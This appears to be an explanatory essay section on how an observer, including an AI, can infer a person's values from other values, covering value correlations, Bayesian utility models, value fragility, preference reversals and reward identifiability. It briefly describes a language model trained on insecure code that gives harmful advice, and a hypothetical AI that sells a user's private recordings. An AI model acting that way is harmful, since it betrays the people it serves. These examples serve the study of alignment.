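Neighbouring values on the circle have compatible goals, so a single action can serve both. Moving abroad alone, for instance, can satisfy a desire for novelty and independence, but it is a poor way to pursue security. Schwartz (2022) argues that people everywhere experience a conflict between openness and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. He also argues that values come partly from people's interests and partly from their anxieties. Success by social standards can calm someone's anxiety as well as confirm their sense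 of competence. Two values that serve the same motive therefore have a common cause.

The circle predicts the order of the correlations but not their size. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly aligned). Neighbours should correlate more positively, or at least less negatively, than values further apart. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, estimated the correlations between the four groups from ten surveys covering 104 countries. Opposite groups correlated negatively. In most countries, two pairs of neighbours correlated positively (openness with self-enhancement, and conservation with self-transcendence) and the other two negatively (openness with self-transcendence, and conservation with self-enhancement). The main divide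 was between values about a person's own interests and abilities and values about their relations with others.

Arithmetic produces some of these negative correlations. Because some people give everything a high rating, Rudnev and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. Suppose that four scores then add up to zero for everyone and that all four vary equally across people. The variance of their sum is zero, which requires 4 + 12r = 0, where r is the average correlation between two scores. So r must be −1/3, whatever people care about. A negative correlation between openness and self-transcendence therefore means that adventurous people rank others lower among their own priorities, though they may still care about others as much as most people do.

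The pattern also differs between populations. Rudnev and colleagues found weaker correlations between neighbouring groups of values in richer countries, so one group predicts the next less well there. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, collected 318 correlation tables from 251,239 people and sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns. The circle fitted well in only three. They also warn that multidimensional scaling, the mapping technique behind much of the earlier support for the circle, is biased towards finding one. An observer who wants to use the circle to predict someone's values should first check whether it holds among people like them.

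### Changing one value and watching the others

Correlations across people don't show what happens when one person's values change. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested this in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009) with students at Cardiff University, 166 of whom they included in the analysis. Each student first ranked 16 values by importance, four from each of Schwartz's broader groups. Most of the students then saw a fictitious average ranking, presented as that of their fellow students, with the four values from one group at the top. They compared it with their own ranking, read a description of people who hold those four values, and explained in writing why students favoured them. A control group instead memorised terms from a passage about memory.

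Finally, everyone ranked 16 new values, again four from each group. For example, a student who had read about loyalty and equality now ranked values such as honesty and social justice. The table shows the average change in rank between the first set of values and the second, where a positive number means a rise in importance.

| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
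|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In every experimental condition, values of the promoted kind rose by more than two places, although nobody had mentioned those particular values. Values of the opposite kind fell by roughly as much. Values of the other two kinds hardly moved, and none of their changes differed significantly from the control group's.

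When some values rise in a ranking, others have to fall, but the format doesn't determine which ones. The opposite group accounted for almost all of the decline, as Schwartz's circle predicts. The fictitious ranking placed the opposite values no lower on average than the unrelated ones, so students weren't simply copying it. The rise in neighbouring values is weaker evidence, because students in the self-transcendence condition read that their peers cared about the welfare of all human beings, which comes close to mentioning social justice. Students completed the second ranking in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show that the changes lasted.

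In another experiment, Maio and colleagues showed people words related to achievement or benevolence. Those who saw achievement words did better at a puzzle and helped the experimenter less, while benevolence words had the opposite effect.

Political attitudes seem to move together less readily. In survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, Coppock and Green (2022) found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose attitudes show what Converse called static constraint, meaning that some attitudes predict others at a given moment. They suggest that elites may hold consistent positions partly because others chide them for inconsistency. A population model needs only static constraint to predict someone's attitudes at a given moment. But if that person then changes their mind about one issue, revising the model's estimates of all their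 related attitudes may make those estimates less accurate.

### How much a correlation narrows a prediction

Suppose the importance people give to tradition and the importance they give to security have a correlation of 0.4. Tomás scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on tradition, where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If the two scores follow a joint bell curve, an observer should expect his score on security to be

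0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6

standard deviations above average. The remaining uncertainty, also in standard deviations, is

√(1 − 0.4²) = √0.84 ≈ 0.92

Before the observer learned anything about Tomás, their uncertainty about his score on security was 1. The best guess has since moved noticeably, but the range of plausible scores has hardly narrowed. There is a 95% chance that his score lies between about −1.2 and 2.4. The chance that he is above average has risen from 50% to about 74%, so he could still easily care less about security than most people do. Halving the uncertainty would require a correlation of about 0.87.

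Knowing more of his values helps, but only if they don't repeat the same information. Suppose n known values each have a correlation of c with the unknown one and of r with each other. Together they account for a share of the variance equal to

nc² / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If both c and r are 0.4, ten known values reduce the uncertainty to about 0.81, and adding more can never reduce it below 0.77. Five values that each have a correlation of 0.4 with security, but none with each other, would reduce it to 0.45. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reduce uncertainty more than a long questionnaire on closely related topics.

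### A Bayesian model of utilities

In *Utilities as Random Variables*, which dates from 2000, Chajewska and Koller (2013) develop a population model that can handle more complicated patterns than a single correlation. Their main application is prenatal diagnosis, where a pregnant woman deciding whether to test for Down's syndrome has to weigh accurate information against the risk that the test causes a miscarriage. They describe each possible outcome by five attributes: which of two tests she has, if any; whether the fetus has Down's syndrome; whether she loses the pregnancy through miscarriage or termination; what she knows about the fetus's condition; and whether she has a successful pregnancy later. These combine into 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers could cover only about 10 outcomes an hour, and people's answers become less consistent as they tire.

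Traditional decision theory takes a person's utilities as given. Chajewska and Koller instead treat the utility of each outcome as a random variable, an unknown quantity to which the observer assigns probabilities. The woman's answers about some outcomes are then evidence about the others. Shoham distinguishes learning that a dinner starts with salmon mousse, which may change how much John would enjoy beef for the main course, from learning that John is a vegetarian, which changes only what an observer should believe about his tastes. Chajewska and Koller's model makes inferences of the second kind.

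**Factored utilities.** The model assumes that a utility is a sum of parts, each of which depends on only a few attributes:

u(outcome) = u₁(C₁) + u₂(C₂) + … + uₖ(Cₖ)

Each C stands for a small set of attributes, and the sets may overlap. If every attribute contributed separately, 9 numbers would determine a woman's utilities for all 108 outcomes. If her feelings about losing the pregnancy also depended on the fetus's condition and on whether she could have a later pregnancy, it would take 13. In both cases, an answer about one outcome is evidence about every other outcome that shares some of its parts.

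**Subpopulations.** The model also assumes that people belong to a few types, and that each type may divide its utilities into parts in its own way. Within a type, the numbers that describe a person's parts follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve for several quantities at once. It has an average for each number and a covariance for each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. Write w for the list of a woman's numbers, μ for the type's averages and Σ for its table of variances and covariances. Her answers are then

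u = Aw + noise

where A is a table that adds up the right parts for each outcome, and the noise allows for errors in her answers.

An answer can now change the prediction for another outcome in three ways. The two outcomes may share a part, their parts may vary together among women of the same type, or the answer may indicate which type the woman probably belongs to. To illustrate the third way with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose two types are equally common. On a scale from 0 to 100, women of one type rate a certain outcome 80 on average and women of the other rate it 40, with a standard deviation of 15 in both types. If a woman rates it 70, that answer is about six times as likely from the first type, so the probability that she belongs to it rises from 0.5 to 0.86. If the types' averages for a second outcome are 60 and 20, and the two outcomes are unrelated within each type,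 her estimated utility for the second outcome rises from 40 to about 54.

**Estimating one person's utilities.** Given a type and a woman's answers, the most probable w is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1/2σ²) ‖Aw − u‖² + ½ (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)

The first term measures how far the estimated utilities are from her answers, and the second measures how far they are from her type's average. The larger the noise variance σ², the less weight her answers get and the closer the estimates stay to that average. The same probability model also gives a distribution for the utilities she wasn't asked about.

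Neither the types nor which women belong to them are known at the start, so Chajewska and Koller estimate both with a procedure called expectation-maximization. Starting from a guess about the types, it calculates the probability that each woman belongs to each type, along with the likely values of her numbers. It then recalculates each type's size, averages and covariances, counting each woman in proportion to her probability of belonging to that type. These two steps repeat until the results settle. An outer search tries different ways of dividing the utilities into parts, adding or removing one attribute at a time, and keeps the changes that make the data more probable.

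Interviewers could use such a model to ask fewer questions. They could choose the questions they expected to reveal the most, stop once they were certain enough, and ask a few extra questions to check that the model fit the woman they were interviewing. If her utilities looked very unusual, they could also check whether she had misunderstood a question.

### What the data on 51 women could show

The real data came from an earlier study at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Chajewska and Koller used the 51 of its 70 participants who had completed the interview. Each gave utilities for 22 outcomes by two methods. On a visual analog scale, a person marks a point on a line between the worst and the best outcome. In a standard gamble, she considers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes and says what chance of the best would make it as good to her as having the outcome in question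 for certain. The two methods are known to give very different numbers, so Chajewska and Koller analysed them separately, and the values the model predicts depend partly on which method the interviewers used.

Among models with one, two and three types, the three-type model did best for both methods. Models with several types scored substantially higher than models with one, and higher still when the types divided their utilities in different ways. This supports the view that the women were not all variations on one pattern. It doesn't establish that there were exactly three types, because no model with more than three was tested.

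Chajewska and Koller caution that the database was too small for the models to represent the true structure of utilities in the population. Their tests on artificial data, where they knew the true structure, suggest how much more data they needed. In a simpler setting with 12 outcomes and two types, the procedure always produced the same structure from samples of 10 to 100 people, whatever the true one was. With 1,000 to 5,000 people, it recovered the true structure or came very close.

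In other simulations, taking the population into account gave more accurate estimates of individuals' utilities than using their answers alone. Chajewska and Koller didn't run the corresponding test of hiding some of the women's answers and seeing whether the model could predict them.

### Personal context and unprecedented outcomes

De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistical prediction works in some domains. Spotify, for example, can use data on other listeners to predict whether he will like a band he has never heard. But he doubts this approach can cover everything people care about.

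One of his objections is that most values depend heavily on context. People with high incomes may be more likely to prefer opera to country music, but many situations are so personal that other people's values are a poor guide, as with the photographer who needs a scorpion by tomorrow morning. A model could account for more of each person's circumstances, but then it would need far more data. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person allow 1,024 combinations, most of which might match nobody in the record.

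But a factored model doesn't need an exact match. If each of the ten facts has a separate effect on a value, the model has to estimate only 11 numbers, and people who share just one fact with the photographer can help estimate that fact's effect. This works less well when the facts interact. The magazine's fee makes the photographer want a scorpion only because he takes photographs, has a studio in his bedroom and believes the species is harmless. A model that adds up separate effects would miss this, and one that allowed for every interaction would again need the enormous dataset.

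Defenders of population models can also point out that deriving a person's values depends on these models. For example, De Font-Reaulx's assumption that Macron's cousin cares about his health rests on a pattern across people. The means-end formula takes such ends as given, so an observer has to learn a stranger's ends from the stranger or estimate them from what other people care about.

A statistical method doesn't necessarily fail for an outcome that has never occurred, because a new outcome can consist of familiar parts. De Font-Reaulx's other objection is that it must fail, since there are no earlier cases to generalise from. Each woman in the prenatal study rated only 22 outcomes, but a factored model assigns a utility to all 108, including any that no woman rated. Language models that predict survey answers can be applied to even more outcomes, since they accept a description of almost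 any outcome in ordinary words.

The reply is weaker when nobody knows which familiar parts a new outcome would have. A new kind of pandemic might combine illness, bereavement and lost work, all of which people already have values about. But someone first has to work out that it would bring those things, and how a particular person feels about the prospect also depends on what they expect it to bring. A record of which values go together doesn't contain either piece of information.

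## The case that little follows from a few known values

Derivation and statistical prediction both work only if some of a person's values reveal others. Some sceptics hold that people have many ends, none of which follows from the rest. Others hold that many values don't exist until someone asks about them, so an observer has nothing to infer.

### Ends that don't derive from one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) that human values are numerous and that people don't derive them from each other. He was replying to people he kept meeting who thought they had found the one simple goal such an AI would need. For example, a mother doesn't come to love her daughter by working out that this serves some further aim. Yudkowsky says human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest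 program that could generate them would be long. He thinks they can't be compressed into a simple utility function, just as a large file can't be compressed into 10 bits.

He also explains how to tell whether someone values one thing only as a means to another. Suppose a man proposes that an AI should maximise complexity, and defends this by saying that the AI would then encourage mothers to love their daughters, since that relationship is complex. If complexity were what he valued, he would instead say that a mother's love matters only because it adds complexity, and that it would stop mattering if the relationship became simpler. Hardly anyone believes that. Miriam, by contrast, would agree that the flu vaccine matters to her only because it prevents the flu.

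In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why people have so many ends. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, but early brains couldn't pursue reproduction as a goal because they couldn't foresee, for example, that eating fat now would help a child survive the winter. In his account, animals instead evolved rewards for many things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sweet and fatty food, sex, alliances and discovering truths. People still want these things when they don't lead to children, as when they have sex with contraception. Someone's love of chocolate therefore doesn't imply that they love music or their children.

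This story gives a reason to expect many ends, but it doesn't establish how many, and Yudkowsky's "thousand shards of desire" is a figure of speech. Parts of it also support inference. He says that when human ancestors became able to reason about consequences in general, they used this ability to get the things that already rewarded them. De Font-Reaulx relies on the same reasoning from ends to means, so the two disagree mainly about how many ends there are. And if the ends come from evolution, most people should share them. Knowing only that a stranger is human, an observer can predict that he loves his children and likes sugar, even though the observer couldn't derive the first from the second.

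### The cost of missing one end

Yudkowsky also claims that value is fragile: an AI could get almost all human values right and still produce a terrible result. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines several minds that each lack one human value. A mind that never got bored might replay a single ideal experience forever. Another might want the feeling of helping a friend or making a discovery, without caring whether it had done either. A third might make real discoveries in a universe where nobody was conscious to enjoy them. He thinks each of these futures would be nearly worthless, though he doesn't claim that every omission would be this bad. *In Praise of Boredom* gives his shortlist of the most important human qualities: sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

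An AI can miss an end entirely and still do well on ordinary predictions. Suppose Lena cares equally about ten things, including her privacy, and an AI knows about the other nine. It has to predict which of two household products she would prefer. If the products' scores on the ten ends follow independent bell curves with the same spread, the AI's estimates have a correlation of √(9/10) ≈ 0.95 with her actual values. The chance that it picks the product she prefers is then

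1/2 + arcsin(0.95)/π ≈ 0.90

A developer who tested the AI on such pairs might be satisfied with it. But suppose the AI can divide a budget of 100 among Lena's ten ends, and each end adds the square root of the amount spent on it to her total. Lena would do best with 10 on each, for a total of 10 × √10 ≈ 31.6. Because the AI's model of her values omits privacy, it spends nothing on privacy and about 11.1 on each of the other nine ends, for a total of 9 × √11.1 ≈ 30. For the same reason, it would sell recordings of her conversations if that raised a little more money.

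Neglecting privacy reduces Lena's total by only about 5% here, before any sale of recordings, because the contributions add up. If they multiplied, a zero for privacy would reduce the total to zero. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses value as a product of factors in this way in *Better Futures* (2025). Yudkowsky's claim that a single omission can ruin the future requires something like multiplication, or a case where pursuing the known ends does unlimited damage to the missing one. Consciousness may well multiply, since a pleasure that nobody feels is arguably worth nothing, but it is less obvious that privacy does. How accurate an AI needs to be therefore depends on both how many ends a person has and how they combine.

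### Different types of values

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has a related worry, that an observer can't treat all values alike because they differ in kind. In *The heterogeneity of human value types* (2022), he imagines a working mother who tells a household AI that she likes chocolate croissants, blue silk dresses, promotions at work, criminal justice reform, Mass on Sundays and her baby being safe. The AI could record how much she likes each one, but Miller thinks it would generalise better if it also distinguished tastes in food or clothes from parental, political and religious values.

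He lists six ways these types differ. People will trade off a choice of hotel against its price, but may refuse to trade off a wedding vow against anything. They exaggerate their political virtue more than their preference for an aisle seat. Types also differ in how heritable they are, how they spread through a culture and when in life they settle. Most importantly for inference, some types predict others much better than average. An AI that learns someone is an Orthodox Jew or a devout Muslim can infer a lot about what they eat, but not much about which films they like. A taste for Art Nouveau buildings may reveal hardly anything about a person's taste in music.

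What a value implies also depends on the reason for it, as with Miriam's vaccine. An ethical vegan probably objects to leather shoes, but someone who is vegan for their health or because of an allergy, as in Miller's other examples, may happily wear them.

Miller gives examples rather than measured correlations, so his post doesn't show how common the weak links are. He concedes that a superintelligent AI with an enormous record of human behaviour could in principle work out the whole structure of human values. But he asks how anyone would know that it had succeeded, and recommends testing an AI on every type of value separately. An AI that predicts someone's tastes in food and films may still be wrong about their religion. Lena's developer made the mistake of testing only on household products.

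### Fifty ends and ten thousand outcomes

A person can have many ends without all of their values being independent. Suppose Lena has 50 ends, not ten, and an AI has to estimate her values for 10,000 outcomes. If her ends add up and she values everything else only as a means, the repaired means-end formula takes the form

V(o) = w₁d₁(o) + w₂d₂(o) + … + w₅₀d₅₀(o)

where each weight w is her stake in one end, and each d is the difference she expects o to make to its chance. If the AI already knows every d, each value it observes gives it one equation with 50 unknowns. Fifty suitably varied values are then enough to calculate all the weights, and the other 9,950 values follow. Yudkowsky could be right that none of Lena's ends derives from another, and half a percent of her values would still determine the rest.

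The observed values have to be varied. If none of the outcomes affects Lena's privacy, her concern for privacy drops out of every equation, and observing a thousand more outcomes of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. In practice, the AI would also need more than 50 observations because people's answers contain errors.

The beliefs are a bigger problem. With 50 ends and 10,000 outcomes, there are 500,000 values of d. If a typical outcome affects only three ends, all but 30,000 of these are zero. Most of the rest will be common knowledge, such as the belief that scorpions sting. But if even 5% are peculiar to Lena, the AI has to find out 1,500 beliefs, thirty times the number of ends. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how the difficulty shifts from learning 10,000 separate values to learning the ends and the beliefs that connect them to outcomes. Different combinations of ends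 and beliefs can also lead to the same behaviour.

### The bottleneck claim

Some writers on AI alignment think that human values have far fewer dimensions than this, perhaps about ten. They suggest that the brain steers behaviour through a bottleneck of a few channels. On this view, the inconsistency of people's values is a good sign, because we would expect it if the brain compresses a lot of information and loses some of it.

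A bottleneck would matter because an AI can learn fewer dimensions from less data. To estimate how much less, its proponents use a result that Abbeel and Ng proved for inverse reinforcement learning. If rewards depend on k features, then

m = 2k / (ε(1 − β))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for a learner to perform within ε of the expert, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here β is the discount factor from the Bellman equation. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features but only 120 million for ten.

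This calculation doesn't show that complex values are impossible to learn, because the formula gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient, and far fewer may be enough. The calculation also starts from a known list of features, as Villin and colleagues' method does. A bottleneck with ten dimensions would be little use to an AI that didn't know how outcomes map onto them, and learning that mapping is much the same problem as learning Lena's beliefs.

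The evidence for a bottleneck is indirect and comes from language models, which may not organise values the way people do. A language model trained to write insecure code can start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects, and one or a few directions in its internal activity seem to control this. The model apparently treats many kinds of bad behaviour as alike. But a single direction can mark things as good or bad only because the rest of the network already represents what those things are.

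People may share many ends even if, as proponents also point out, a few statistical components can account for most of the variation in their preferences. Variation reflects only what people disagree about. If everyone hated pain equally, that hatred would contribute nothing to the variation, however much pain mattered to each person. Even if the brain has only a few basic rewards, people may learn complicated values from them, because what they come to want also depends on their experiences.

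A more direct test would be to ask people many questions about their values and see when further answers stop improving the predictions. Proponents expect this to happen after roughly 150 comparisons if values have about ten dimensions. Until such a test confirms it, the claim that values have so few dimensions is a hypothesis that would make inference easier if true.

### Preferences that depend on the question

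The other sceptical view is that people often construct a preference on the spot, so their answer depends on how they are asked. The classic evidence is *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971). If a person has one stored value for each of two bets, they should put the higher price on the bet they choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that this would often fail, because they thought people attend mostly to the probabilities when choosing and to the amounts of money when naming a price.

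They paired safe bets with risky ones with about the same average gain. One safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The risky bet paired with it offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair, without playing them. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket to each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

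The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) then put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students (83%) never made it. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and their ratings were as high when they reversed as when they didn't, so indifference between the bets doesn't explain the reversals.

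In the second experiment, people stated the highest price they would pay for a bet, which discouraged them from overpricing the risky ones. The third was designed to rule out carelessness. Fourteen students took part one at a time, played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made each choice three times, and before the third time the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. They also named each selling price three times, under rules that made it best to state what the bet was worth to them. The table gives the rate of each kind of reversal, calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

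| Experiment | People | Stakes | Price | Chose safe, then priced risky higher | Chose risky, then priced safe higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Imaginary | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Imaginary | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Real | Selling | 56% | 11% |

One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen a safe bet over a risky one all three times, but had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the risky one at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices. No single pair of values for the two bets fits all his answers. An AI given only his choices would infer that he valued the safe bet more, which is the opposite of what his prices imply.

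The economists David Grether and Charles Plott retested the effect in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). The reversals persisted when they changed the method, and were more common when people had money at stake, though later theoretical work has questioned the measure behind that comparison. Other conditions can make reversals less frequent, as Cox and Grether showed in 1996 (Collins and James, 2015).

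These experiments are strong evidence that people don't simply look up a stored number for each bet, but they don't show that nothing is stored. The two bets in each pair were worth nearly the same on average, so a small change in emphasis could easily reverse their order. Nobody would expect the students to prefer a version of the same bet with a smaller prize. They presumably wanted more money throughout, and an observer who knew this could predict that they would want to play any of these bets.

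A constructed answer can also be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually too little. Suppose someone moves 70% of the way from the prize to the bet's average value. They would price the $4 bet at about $3.97 and the $16 bet at about $7.56, even though the bets' average values are almost the same. An observer who knew this rule could predict the person's price for a new bet. In the second experiment, the ratio between the two prizes was correlated with which bet people priced higher (0.55) but not with which they chose (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses had a correlation of 0.82 with how many people chose the safe bet, but no such effect on prices. An AI can use patterns like these only if it represents the question people were asked as well as the outcome.

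### Reasons behind preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think people construct their preferences, but they see this as a reason to look for what people construct them from. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that preference is a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. The reasons behind a preference involve "thick" concepts like honesty, health and beauty, which both describe and evaluate. They argue that an AI that doesn't know why someone prefers an option is unlikely to extend that person's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

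One proposed model of decisions has three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then weighs the results against each other where possible, and then decides. Suppose Owen's friend asks what he thinks of her novel, which is bad. Telling her so would be honest but unkind. How he weighs honesty against kindness may depend on the situation. If she is about to spend her savings on publishing the novel, honesty may matter more to him than if she wrote it only for fun.

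Suppose someone invents a program that secretly softens critical messages before the recipient reads them. Owen has never heard of it, so he has no stored preference about it. But if he has a stable idea of honesty, an AI that understands it can predict that he will find the program kind but dishonest. This inference from one value to another works because he applies the same standards to the program as to the novel. Preferences that people construct on the spot can therefore still be predictable if they construct them from stable standards.

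Those standards may be hard to learn, though. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the action contributes to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's decisions alone reveal enough about such concepts. They suggest taking some of the meaning from language models, which have learned how people use evaluative words, and building it into a more structured model of human reasoning. An AI might then start with what most people mean by "honest" and only have to learn where Owen differs.

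How a person weighs his evaluations against each other is harder to predict than the evaluations themselves. We can know that Owen finds the program kind but dishonest without knowing whether he supports it, and his decision about the novel may be a poor guide if his weights change with the situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to explain many apparent inconsistencies by people's limited time and mental capacity, and would rely more on decisions made after longer deliberation. That may help with hasty choices, but the students in the third gambling experiment had repeated chances to reconsider, and many still reversed.

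A person may sometimes have no way to weigh their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who has to choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If they found them equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide it, but it may not. Some evidence suggests that such gaps are common. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. An AI that assigns every outcome a single number can't accurately predict the preferences of a person with such a gap, because it can't represent the lack of a preference.

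## Whether ends can be told from means and from beliefs

To derive someone's values, an observer has to start from that person's ends, but mostly sees means. De Font-Reaulx therefore also reasons backwards, inferring from Miriam's desire for the vaccine that she wants to avoid the flu. But if her employer requires the vaccine, she may want it only to keep her job and hardly care about the flu.

### From a means back to an end

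Suppose that, before learning anything about Miriam, an observer gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to her main concern being her own health, protecting her frail father or keeping her job. The observer also thinks she would want the vaccine with a probability of 0.6 if her main concern were her health, 0.7 if it were her father and 0.9 if it were her job. Multiplying the two probabilities for each concern gives 0.30, 0.21 and 0.18. Dividing each product by their total, 0.69, gives the probability of each concern once the observer learns that she wants the vaccine.

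Suppose the observer learns that Miriam also wants to wear a mask at her father's home. The probability that she would want this is 0.8 if her main concern is her father and 0.2 otherwise.

| Main reason | At the start | She wants the vaccine | She also wants the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own health | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Protecting her father | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Keeping her job | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

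Wanting the vaccine barely distinguishes the three reasons, because all of them make it likely. Wanting the mask is much better evidence, because only one of the reasons makes that likely. Money is an extreme case. It is useful for almost any end, so wanting it reveals very little about what someone wants it for. A photographer's wanting a live scorpion by tomorrow morning reveals far more, because a scorpion is useful for few ends.

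The observer can predict other values without being certain about the end. Suppose the probability that Miriam would want her father's carer to get vaccinated is 0.9 if her main concern is her father and 0.1 otherwise. At the start, the observer should put the probability that she wants this at 0.34. Learning about the vaccine leaves it at 0.34, and learning about the mask raises it to 0.61.

This calculation assumes that, for any given reason, the two wants are independent of each other. If Miriam wants both the vaccine and the mask simply because her doctor recommended them, then her wanting the mask is weaker evidence that her father is her reason than the table suggests. The calculation also assumes she has a single main reason, although she may well have all three.

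### Rewarding the means and rewarding the end

More observations of the same kind won't necessarily settle the matter, because different reward functions can make the same course of action best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function leave the best course of action unchanged. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential between states to the reward. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition may make a worse course of action look best.

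This example uses Miriam's earlier rewards and risks (4% with the vaccine, 12% without it). The potential is −12 before she decides, −4 once she is vaccinated, −12 if she goes without, and 0 at the end of the winter. The middle column below shows the shaped rewards, ignoring discounting. The last column replaces the rewards for how the winter turns out with their average, calculated separately with and without the vaccine.

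| What happens | True reward | Shaped reward | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the vaccine | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| She goes without | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flu after vaccination | −100 | −96 | 0 |
| No flu after vaccination | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Flu without vaccination | −100 | −88 | 0 |
| No flu without vaccination | 0 | +12 | 0 |

All three reward functions make getting the vaccine better by 8, so they predict the same choice, but they attribute different values to Miriam. Shaping alone leaves her preferences between winters unchanged. The rises and falls in potential cancel out along the way, so every possible winter scores exactly 12 more than it did under the true rewards, and a winter with the flu is still 100 worse than one without. Shaping only changes when the reward arrives, as if Miriam felt relief at the clinic and a bigger disappointment if she fell ill later.

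Averaging the rewards removes the end. Under the averaged rewards, Miriam likes being vaccinated but is indifferent to the flu. If the vaccine stopped working, only the averaged rewards would still give her a reason to get it.

An observer may be able to rule out that someone simply values a means for its own sake by watching what they do with it. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards its destination without penalising it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Similarly, if Miriam valued each injection for its own sake, she might go back for another the following week. If she doesn't, the averaged rewards still fit her behaviour only if they apply to the first shot and no other. An observer can reasonably consider that unlikely, but this judgement comes from the prior.

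### What other evidence can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of evidence can't determine about a reward function, even with unlimited data from one environment. They call a change like the one in the last column "S′-redistribution", where S′ is the next state. It alters the rewards for particular results of an action but keeps their average the same.

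| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices in which costlier mistakes are rarer | Shaping and redistribution |
| Comparisons between whole courses of events | Some shaping, and rewards for unreachable events |
| Comparisons between stretches of any length | Only rewards for impossible events |

The comparisons in the table include mistakes, which are more common when the options are closer in value. These comparisons are more informative than perfect ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one option is. The results depend on people making mistakes in exactly the modeled pattern, so real comparisons would rule out fewer possibilities.

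An observer can sometimes learn a person's ends by asking her to compare outcomes, even when her choices don't reveal them. Suppose the observer asks Miriam to compare two winters. She is vaccinated in both but catches the flu in only one. The averaged rewards score both winters at +8, which implies that she is indifferent between them. If she strongly prefers to stay well, the observer can reject the averaged rewards. Her decision about whether to get vaccinated could never reveal this preference, because she can't choose which of the two winters she gets.

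Skalse and colleagues show that most of these kinds of evidence are enough to work out the best course of action in the same environment, so the ambiguity is often harmless for an AI that acts only where it learned. But if an action's results change, a reward function that fits the old evidence can imply almost anything about that action's value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that behaviour in a fixed environment does not determine the rewards for events that cannot happen there.

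Observing people in several environments can remove much of this ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for when two environments are enough. It assumes that two experts, one in each environment, have the same rewards, which depend only on the state and the action, and that both choose well while varying their actions somewhat. For each action, the observer writes down how likely it is to lead from each state to every other in each environment, and combines these tables with the discount factors into one large matrix. With |S| states, the matrix has 2|S| columns. The observer can recover the rewards, up to an added constant, if and only if the matrix's rank (the number of columns that carry independent information) is 2|S| − 1. The rank is one less than the number of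 columns because adding the same constant to every reward never affects behaviour.

Observing two experts in the same environment can also be enough to recover their rewards, provided they discount the future at different rates and the available actions have sufficiently different effects. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in a third environment may not need to recover the rewards.

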